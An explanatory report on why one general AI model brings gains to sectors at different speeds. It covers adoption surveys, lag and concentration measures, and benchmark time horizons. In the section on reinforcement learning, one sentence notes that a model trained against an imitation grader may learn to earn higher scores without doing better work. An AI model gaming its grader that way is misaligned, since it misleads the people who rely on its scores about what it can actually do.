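# How one general AI system spreads unevenly across sectors, and how standards and market concentration affect the pace

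## What does it mean for one AI system to spread unevenly?

A general AI system is one model, or a product built on it, that can do many kinds of work without anyone rebuilding it for each. Familiar examples are the chatbots and agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which the same trained model can draft a contract, fix a program and summarise a site inspection. Suppliers often release a new version to customers in every industry on the same day, but the benefits arrive far less evenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes adoption as "highly uneven across countries, sectors, and occupations", and a sector that has the software may still wait months or years before its work gets cheaper or better. People who argue about how fast AI is spreading often have different events in mind, so precise terms are especially important here.

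### How one model reaches many sectors

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that they appeared simultaneously in the ChatGPT Work app, the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI's application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to the model and receives answers. The release was an upgrade, meaning a new model version, or a change to an existing one, that makes the system more capable. This single upgrade applied to several domains, which are the kinds of work or sectors in which people use the system. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists gains that OpenAI reported in spreadsheets and slides, code, and scientific work. OpenAI also tested the model on legal assignments.

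A model can also arrive as a feature inside software that people already have. Three days after the release, Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced that GPT-6.2 Sol was starting to reach users of Word, Excel and PowerPoint through the Copilot assistant. A software vendor or platform that brings AI to a sector this way is an intermediary. In September, GitHub (2026) added the earlier GPT-6 Astra to the menu of models in its coding assistant, also called Copilot, across about a dozen programming tools. Business customers got the model automatically unless an administrator had blocked it.

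Older technologies seldom arrived like this. A factory that wanted a steam engine or an electric motor had to buy one and find room for it, and a better design didn't improve the machines it already had. Hybrid corn is a purer case, because breeders had to develop superior hybrids separately for each locality. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traced the spread across the United States of hybrid seed that yielded some 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary varieties. Hybrids reached 10 percent of corn acreage, a proxy for when good seed became available, in 1936 in parts of Iowa and only after 1948 in parts of Alabama. Much of the apparent delay among southern farmers was time spent waiting for seed that would grow in the South.

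A hosted model runs in data centres, so when the supplier replaces it there, every customer who calls it gets the new one. The supplier can also withdraw a model from every customer at once. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (2026) recounts that the company disabled both for every customer within hours. Nobody could have shut down the steam engines of Lancashire this way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads, alongside APIs, cloud services and integration into applications, as a way for a model to reach the market. Downloads are a partial exception, because a firm that runs its own copy chooses when to upgrade.

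*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) contrasts the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which began in particular sectors, with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), which it describes as spreading through virtually all industries from the outset. That is about right as a description of where the technology is available, but an industry can have access to it without using it or benefiting from it.

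### Four stages, and three meanings of "diffusion"

An upgraded AI model benefits a sector only if it can do the task, firms in the sector can get it, they use it, and their output or its quality improves. These four stages are capability, availability, use and gain. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a similar sequence. It distinguishes the invention of new methods, innovation in the form of products, adoption by a person or firm, and diffusion, the social process through which adoption rises. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, gives a legal example: a developer trains a better language model, someone uses it to power a new legal research tool, and law firms adopt the tool. The gain would be better or cheaper legal work.

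Even when a model is hosted, some customers have to wait for access after it is ready. Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026) announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model would begin its rollout on Microsoft's Foundry cloud service through a limited-access programme. Availability also depends on what a sector needs. A building firm can use a general chatbot on release day, but it has to wait for someone to make a tool that reads its drawings and schedules.

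Use takes longer to spread than availability. Narayanan and Kapoor write that adoption "is about software use, not availability", and people need time to change their habits even when a product is free and online. The reported adoption rate also depends on whether it measures use by individuals or adoption by organisations. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) found that 65% of public sector workers surveyed in the EU use generative AI, while only 19% say that their organisation has adopted AI.

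Adoption here means that a firm or worker uses the system at all, regardless of how much. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured the text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced for OpenAI's business customers. That output grew roughly sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had already adopted by the start of that period. A count of adopting firms would not reflect the growth among existing adopters.

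Use without gain is common enough to deserve its own stage. Hospitals used a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a health-records company, that had looked accurate in the company's internal tests. In practice, Narayanan and Kapoor report, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and buried physicians in false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is information a hospital has only once somebody has spotted the illness. More often the gain is merely late. The same essay cites the historian Paul David on electrification: for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed in productivity statistics, and factories gained only once their owners had redesigned the layout and retrained the workers. Economists call such spending, on data, training, software and reorganisation, complementary investment.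 *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) has a compact warning on the whole sequence: "exposure is not adoption, adoption is not productivity". (Exposure is the share of tasks that AI could affect, so it belongs to the first stage.)

People use the word "diffusion" for each of the last three stages. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule about availability called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that the rule expanded export controls on advanced chips and on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within months, the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule.

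Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) defines diffusion as use and estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of the year. According to a note by Our World in Data, Microsoft's estimates for late 2025 cover selected AI websites and apps but leave out AI features inside other software. Figures of this kind therefore miss people who use a model only through a word processor, although many sectors may get their AI through intermediaries.

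The OECD, which publishes much of the research on productivity, has used "diffusion" to refer to productivity gains. *Frontier Firms, Technology Diffusion and Public Policy* uses "productivity diffusion" to mean that lagging firms catch up with the leaders in how much they produce from given inputs. *The best versus the rest* treats a widening productivity gap between firms as a possible sign of slower diffusion. Because the word has more than one meaning, someone who says AI is diffusing at record speed and someone who says it has hardly begun to diffuse can both be right.

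### How long sectors wait, and how far apart they are

A domain's lag is the time from an upgrade's release until the domain gains from it, which is the fourth stage. The lag therefore includes any delay between the software's arrival and the gain. Suppose a supplier releases an upgrade, and the software domain gains from it after 2 months, law after 9 and construction after 31. The average lag is (2 + 9 + 31) / 3 = 14 months. The spread of lags, the time between the first domain to gain and the last, is 31 − 2 = 29 months.

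Suppose instead that all three sectors insist on a common approval process before they rely on the upgrade. Software firms, which would have started at once, now start ten months later, and law firms start six months later. Construction firms start seven months earlier because they no longer have to run their own checks. The spread falls from 29 months to 12, but the average lag rises from 14 months to 17.

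| Hypothetical case | Software | Law | Construction | Average lag | Spread of lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original upgrade | 2 | 9 | 31 | 14 | 29 |
| Common approval process | 12 | 15 | 24 | 17 | 12 |
| Better tools for software and law only | 1 | 4 | 31 | 12 | 30 |
| Training programme in construction only | 2 | 9 | 16 | 9 | 14 |

*All figures are in months and invented for illustration.*

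The third case is the opposite, with sectors gaining sooner on average but ending up slightly further apart. In the fourth, both numbers fall. Evidence that sectors gain sooner is therefore not evidence that they gain closer together, or vice versa.

Both measures are crude. The spread depends only on the first and last domains, so in the original case law could slip from month 9 to month 30 without changing it. The average gives a small sector the same weight as a large one. Anyone using these measures must also decide what counts as having gained, much as Griliches had to choose 10 percent of acreage. Suppliers also replace models quickly. GPT-6.2 came out about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra arrived on Foundry. By month 31 construction would be running some later version, so its lag is best read as the time until it gets the benefits that the original upgrade first made possible.

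A sector that never gains has no lag to measure, and leaving it out makes both numbers look better than they should. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, handled such cases by fitting an S-shaped curve to each area's use of hybrid seed and estimating when the rise began, how steep it was, and the ceiling at which it levelled off. In western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, use levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent of acreage because the new seed didn't pay on poor dry land. Those areas would never have reached Iowa's level without better seed or a better market for corn.

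### General purpose technologies and standards

Economists class AI with steam, electricity and computers as a general purpose technology. The standard definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, who also modelled how the makers and users of such a technology depend on each other. Many sectors use the technology as an input, it has the potential to keep improving, and its improvement makes research and development in those sectors more productive. They call this third property innovational complementarity. For example, a better language model makes it more worthwhile for a legal software company to build a contract checker. *AI and the Economy* (2026) judges that AI meets all three conditions, and warns that the usual abbreviation, GPT, is unrelated to the GPT in OpenAI's model names, which stands for "generative pre-trained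 transformer".

The third property explains why a general purpose technology can be used in every sector and still benefit some more than others. Part of its value comes from inventions that each sector has yet to make.

Those inventions have to connect to the technology and to one another, and standards help them do so. A standard is a shared technical specification that lets separately made products work together. It may be formal, like the plug dimensions published by a standards body, or customary, like the request format of a popular API that other software makers copy because their customers already know it. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) observes that complementary innovations come more easily in a standardised network. Standards also affect switching cost, which is what a customer must spend or give up to change supplier.

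### Market concentration and where it can occur

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a single firm with the whole market. The U.S. Department of Justice treats markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which includes a market split equally among five firms (2,000) but not six (1,667).

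Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so four equal firms would score 2,500, compared with 3,000 for the unequal four. If the two smallest of the unequal four merged, the index would rise by 400 points to 3,400. Under the department's guidelines, an increase of more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market creates a presumption that a merger harms competition. The result also depends on which kind of market share one uses, since an AI company's share of paying subscribers may differ from its share of API revenue.

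Concentration can occur among the AI suppliers that train models, among the intermediaries that put those models into office software, health records or phones, and among the firms in the industry that uses them. High concentration at one of these stages doesn't imply high concentration at another. GitHub, for example, is a single intermediary, but its assistant offers models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If thousands of small building contractors all bought their planning software from one vendor, and that vendor drew equally on three AI suppliers, the concentration index would be close to zero for the contractors, 10,000 for the vendor and about 3,333 for the suppliers.

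## How far apart are sectors in their use of AI?

In spring 2026, about 40% of US businesses in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, were using AI, compared with about 14% in retail. Surveys like the one behind these figures show what share of a sector uses AI on a certain date, but not the month the sector began to gain from a particular upgrade. The size of the gap also depends on whom the surveyors ask and what they count as use.

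### The US Census survey

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. The sample is about 1.2 million employers outside farming. Each employer gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks, and the bureau publishes new results every two weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether the business used AI in the last two weeks "in any of its business functions".

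That winter the bureau added a supplement of more detailed questions on AI, which about 117,000 businesses answered, a response rate of around 10%. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, which counts a firm with 1,000 workers a hundred times as much as a firm with 10, the figure was 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure was 50% to 60%.

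Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. Marketing and sales was one of those functions for 52% of them, strategy and business development for 45%, and IT for 41%. Use in production, distribution and sourcing was among the least common. A builder that uses AI only to write advertisements therefore counts as an adopter under this definition, even though its construction work hasn't changed.

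*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports AI use by sector for the survey round that ended on 3 May 2026. Use was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% for all businesses. By November, the overall figure had reached 25.0%, according to Goldman Sachs's reading of the Census data, as relayed in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Computing and publishing firms were above 60%, but they are only parts of the information sector, so their figures don't show how much the whole sector's use grew after May.

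Other sectors also have wide internal gaps. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, puts AI use in health care and social assistance at 27.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, three percentage points above the figure for all businesses. Nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

Single readings for a sector are noisy. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, puts their standard errors at about 1 to 3 percentage points. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Census figure of 45% for the information sector in late March 2026, about five points above the figure for early May. The drop is more likely to be sampling error than a sign that thousands of software and media companies stopped using AI within six weeks.

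### Other countries, and what businesses pay for

Much the same sectors lead elsewhere. Across the OECD countries with data, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025. Information and communication led with 57.3%, followed by professional and scientific services with 36.8%. In Sweden, 87.9% of information and communication firms used AI. Firm size made about as much difference as industry, since 52.0% of large firms used AI and only 17.4% of small ones. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* also ranks information, media and telecommunications first, at 38%.

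AI adoption can also be measured from payments instead of surveys. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) gives Ramp's overall adoption rate as 55.9% in September. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) ranks Ramp's industries by adoption: information first, with finance and insurance close behind, then manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and finally accommodation and food services.

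Ramp's ranking conflicts with the Census results below the top sectors. In the Census survey, health care is above the national average and manufacturing and retail lag, but in Ramp's data health care comes after both. This may be because Ramp misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and a clinic may get its AI through its health-records system. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of US businesses. The information sector leads, and finance and professional services are well ahead of most others, but the order of the sectors behind them is much less certain.

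### What the suppliers' own records add

Suppliers can see what customers do with a model without relying on anyone's memory. Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and two universities, used records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organisations buy and administer centrally. They compared jobs using 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, all from six months after each organisation adopted the product. They classified tasks using a subset of 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations. They also compared 417 US public companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise with 11,784 for which they found no account.

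The adopters were much bigger, with a median of 2,934 employees compared with 424 for non-adopters. Among otherwise similar companies, those with more buildings and equipment per worker were generally less likely to adopt. A company without an account may still use a rival's product.

Within the adopting organisations, use was spread across many jobs. In the average organisation, about 11% of weekly users were engineers and technical staff, 9% were executives, founders and partners, and 5% were finance and accounting staff. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same organisation, and executives sent fewer. Without knowing how many people each organisation employed in each role, we can't tell from these shares whether an engineer is more likely to use the product than an accountant.

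Industries differed less in their use of the product than one might expect, and much of that use was office work common to all sectors. Documentation and technical writing, technical digital work, and communication were among the most common tasks in every major industry. Finance workers were more likely to try financial and tax tasks, and retail workers were more likely than manufacturing workers to try sales and marketing tasks. But these differences were smaller when the researchers counted messages instead of people who had tried a task at least once.

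Output grew sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026, and in early 2026 use accelerated among all groups of customers at the same time, whether they had adopted recently or long before. An upgrade, such as a better model or a new product feature, would have this effect, although the study doesn't identify the cause.

Anthropic publishes similar data about its model Claude, sorted by type of task. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations in August 2025. Education had risen from 9% to 12% in eight months, while business and financial tasks had fallen from 6% to 3%. Financial use still grew if total use more than doubled over that period. These shares are also a poor guide to use by sector, because a bank programmer's work counts as computing. Companies that use Claude through the API handed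 over whole tasks in 77% of their use, compared with about half of use in the Claude app.

### Why the numbers disagree

Published adoption rates for roughly the same period range from under 20% to nearly 90%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three US surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms had adopted AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI at work. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions executives, implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

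Allen thinks the biggest reason is the difference between counting firms and counting workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of US firms but have 27% of the jobs. Firms with 250 or more are 0.9% of firms and have 56% of the jobs. If all of those large firms adopted AI and no others did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% counting firms and 56% counting workers.

This can't be the whole explanation, though, because weighting the Census supplement by employment raises its figure only from 18% to 32%, still 46 points short of the executives' 78%. Allen's other explanations probably matter more than the note suggests. Census respondents may think the question covers only substantial use, about a tenth of them don't know the answer, and executives may feel some pressure to say their firm uses AI. Even within the Census supplement, the figure depends on what counts as use: 18% of firms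 used AI in a business function, while in 23% of firms workers used it for their tasks. At the high end, Benaich cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use by their organisation, but 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

| Source | Who and when | What counts as use | Overall | Highest sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | US employers, spring 2026 | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 19.8% | Information, 39.7% |
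| OECD | Firms in OECD countries with data, 2025 | Firm reports using AI | 20.2% | Information and communication, 57.3% |
| Allen, from the Real-Time Population Survey | US workers, November 2025 | Generative AI at work | 41% | Finance, 63% (of five industries compared) |
| Benaich, from Ramp | Ramp's US business customers, September 2026 | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% | Information |
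| Yu and colleagues | S&P 500 companies, 2025 | Annual filing describes AI in production or deeper use | 21% | Software and services, 77% |

Reported AI use also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the reported rate rising from about 10% to 17% when the bureau broadened the question to any business function. In Europe, where the main survey covers any business purpose, the share of firms using AI at all is on average five times the share using it in production.

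The change affected some sectors far more than others. According to Allen, reported adoption rose by 47% (10.6 points) in professional services and by 159% (7.5 points) in manufacturing. Adoption therefore went from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. The ratio between the two sectors fell from 4.8 to 2.7, mostly because a manufacturer that used AI only in its accounts department could now answer yes, but the gap rose from 18 to 21 percentage points. Joining the old and new series would show manufacturing catching up, which largely didn't happen. A government shutdown also interrupted the survey in October and November 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

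Older comparisons need particular care. AI use rates of 18% for information businesses and 1.4% for the lowest sector imply a ratio of 13 to 1. Yu and colleagues give the 18% as the information sector's average for 2023–2024, under the production-only question. The older ratio is a poor guide to 2026, when the ratio between information and retail was under 3 to 1.

The survey's wording changed a second time in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that the bureau, following an executive order, now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In Kent Applied's table, the rate for all businesses fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey with the new wording, then rose to 25.0%. The rate for health care fell from 27.6% to 24.6%. The two readings so far are too few to separate an effect of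 the wording from noise.

### Are the gaps closing?

Most claims that lagging sectors are catching up rest on ratios or growth rates, which favour sectors that start low. If the share of firms using AI rises from 10% to 20% in one sector and from 40% to 50% in another, the gap stays at 30 points, but the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5. Sectors where most firms already use AI have little room to grow. Among Swedish information and communication firms, the share is 87.9% and can grow by only about 14% before it reaches 100%.

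OECD figures for 2025 show that AI use grew by 62.5% in accommodation and food services and by 59.1% in construction, compared with 25.8% to 51.7% in other industries. Use in information and communication reached 57.3%, so even at the lowest of these growth rates it rose by almost 12 percentage points. If construction was still below the all-industry average of 20.2%, it gained at most 7.5 points, so the gap between the two sectors widened in percentage points even though construction's relative growth was faster.

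Among US workers, the gap between finance and manufacturing stayed about the same in percentage points. Allen reports that use of generative AI at work rose by 14.5 points in manufacturing in the year to November 2025, which implies a rise from 25% to about 39.5%. In finance it grew by around 30% to reach 63%, which is also a rise of about 14.5 points. The ratio of finance to manufacturing use fell from 1.9 to 1.6. Manufacturing workers had not yet reached the roughly 48% that finance workers had reached a year earlier, which suggests that manufacturing was more than a year behind in adoption.

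Finance has been one of the faster sectors to adopt AI. Under the old Census question, its rate of AI use rose from about 7% to 17% in the year to September 2025. That gain was roughly twice manufacturing's entire rate at the time, so the gap between the two sectors widened in percentage points.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner. When the new question began in November 2025, Goldschlag found that firms in manufacturing, wholesale trade and educational services expected their adoption to rise by 5 to 6 points in six months, while finance and professional services expected about 3. Those increases would have narrowed the gaps in points too. But by May the Census Bureau described use in many sectors as relatively steady, and use in information and finance had not changed significantly since December. The clearest convergence is between health care and the economy as a whole. Kent Applied's twelve-week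 averages show health care's lead over all businesses shrinking from 2.9 points to 1.8 between the winter and the early autumn, because use grew faster in the rest of the economy.

The gap in AI use between large and small firms has been widening. In Willison's averages of six successive surveys, use among firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Use among firms with five to nine employees was 21.1% in October, and Lichtenberg reports that growth has slowed among firms with fewer than ten. Sectors made up mostly of small firms could therefore fall behind even if firms of the same size adopt AI at the same pace in every sector.

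### Depth of use and profits

A sector can have high adoption but shallow use. Yu and colleagues tried to measure depth among companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US public companies. They took the passages about AI from each company's annual filing to the US securities regulator, where false statements carry legal risk, and had a language model score them from 1 (no current use) to 5 (AI deep in the company's strategy and operations). In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5. Another 10% scored 4, which means they used AI in production and expected a financial result from it. Two thirds of the companies that scored 5 were technology companies.

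| Industry group, 2025 | No current use | Exploring | In specific products or processes | In production | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and services | 0% | 0% | 23% | 7% | 70% |
| Banks | 8% | 0% | 85% | 8% | 0% |
| Retailing | 24% | 12% | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| Utilities | 48% | 13% | 35% | 3% | 0% |
| Energy | 55% | 14% | 23% | 5% | 5% |

*Shares of S&P 500 companies, from Yu and colleagues, rounded.*

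Finance is near the top of every adoption table, close behind software, and almost all of these banks use AI somewhere. But none had integrated it deeply, and in depth of use finance is much nearer to retail than to software. Filings are an imperfect guide, since a company may use AI heavily without telling investors, but across industries the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Ramp's adoption rates in 2025.

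It is harder to establish whether deeper use of AI improves a company's results. Among technology companies between 2016 and 2025, the average net profit margin was 14.4% at score 1, 12.4% at score 3 and 17.4% at score 5. Yu and colleagues call this a J-curve, in which profits dip while a company reorganises and then recover. They do not claim that AI caused the difference, and the highest scorers include large companies such as Meta that were very profitable before generative AI arrived. Revenue per employee had no significant association with adoption. In the Census supplement, firms that use AI more broadly also report better commercial performance, but successful firms may have more money and staff to spare for AI.

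Executives report little gain from AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

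## Does one model improve at every kind of work at the same time?

Some of the gaps between sectors begin before any firm has made a decision, because a new model is better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish a job without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate between August and mid-October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Reluctance to use AI can hardly explain the difference, since the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October.

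An upgrade usually raises most of a model's abilities, but by different amounts and from different starting points. Researchers call this uneven profile of abilities jagged. For example, leading systems answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in an image (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### Why training favours some abilities

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents and code. The model learns most about what people have written about at length, such as programming, and much less about what they rarely write about, such as how a plasterer judges whether a wall is dry enough to paint.

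Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from this later stage, so progress depends heavily on which tasks have a good grader. Automated tests can grade a program, a simple comparison can grade a maths problem with a known answer, and software can check every step of a formal proof. Grading a legal strategy takes an expert, or another model that imitates one. Experts are slow and disagree with each other, and a model trained against an imitation may learn to earn higher scores without doing better work.

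A model also improves faster at work where feedback comes quickly. If a set of tests takes one minute to run, a single computer can grade 1,440 attempts a day, whereas a research project that takes six months to evaluate yields only two results a year. Feedback is also slow in physical work, because robots move slowly and break things. There are also far fewer recordings of skilled manual work to learn from than pages of text.

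Software has plentiful data, automatic checks and quick feedback, and it consists of text, so we can't tell from its lead which of these advantages matters most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, emphasises checking. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The favoured domains can change, because developers can sometimes build a check where none existed. In a simulator, for example, a robot can fall over thousands of times without being damaged.

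### Measuring progress in human time

Percentage scores are a poor way to compare domains. A model that scores 60% on a law test and 40% on a chemistry test may have faced harder questions in chemistry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, instead measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the time the model spends working. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically take a fraction of the human time on tasks they complete.

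METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the measure to nine existing benchmarks. For most of them, METR estimated how long each task takes a person and fitted a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Leaving aside a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, the curve is:

log-odds of success = β × log₂(h / t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR assumed a β of 0.6, the average on its own software and research tasks. At that value, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

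| Domain | 50% horizon, first half of 2025 | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | Length barely predicts difficulty | Not meaningful |

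*From METR. Newer models have since overtaken the horizons.*

Computer use was about two years behind the leading group, since a fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings at four months each. Poor mouse control may have been part of the problem. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks.

Self-driving looks like a different case because it started from a different point and also improved more slowly. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows only 2.3-fold. But Tesla's driving software is a separate system built for one purpose, so its slow progress is weak evidence of how a general model would improve. The other rows have a milder form of the same weakness, because METR followed the best model in each domain at each date,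 which wasn't always the same model.

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. It also warned that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning. The benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so its table probably understates how uneven models are.

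The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds outside software, a domain whose horizon is about two minutes, as it was for computer use in early 2025, could seem to catch up quickly and then slow down.

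In November 2026, METR followed up these measurements with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

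But judgement is improving too. On the evaluation-design tasks, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Tests closer to paid work

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2025, covers more of the economy than a coding test, so it is more relevant to how much lags vary across sectors. Chatterji and colleagues describe it as a set of tasks, written by experts, that span 44 occupations and nine sectors and show where models can produce work of professional quality. Large gains in a few occupations could raise the overall score, so the results for each occupation matter more here than the average.

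*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), by contrast, is a benchmark covering eleven domains in which its makers think advanced AI will be most valuable, including chip design, finance, law and biology. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%, but the tasks are meant to be very hard, so this doesn't show that models are of little use to lawyers or bankers. The benchmark also can't show how far behind the slowest sectors are, because it leaves out the sectors that its makers expect to matter least.

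Even within software, automatic grading can overstate a model's ability. METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't easily use, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. A program can check far more easily whether code runs than whether another programmer can maintain it.

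OpenAI's internal figures come from jobs its researchers wanted done. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assigned. The figures understate progress if researchers handed over more ambitious work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned which jobs suited agents.

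The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these results with what benchmarks would predict. He finds that at 80% reliability, the horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His calculation depends on converting scores on a general index of AI capability into METR's units. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would shorten the observed horizon. But even if these problems inflated the OpenAI ratio fivefold, the horizon implied by benchmarks would still be more than six times as long as the observed one.

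### Mathematics, robots and research taste

Mathematics in 2026 shows how far a model can get where answers are easy to check. A counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, for three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

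OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra allows a comparison within a single model. In November, three computer scientists solved a problem that had been open for decades by devising a method guaranteed to quickly find the cheapest way to connect a network. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they credited the main ideas to this model.

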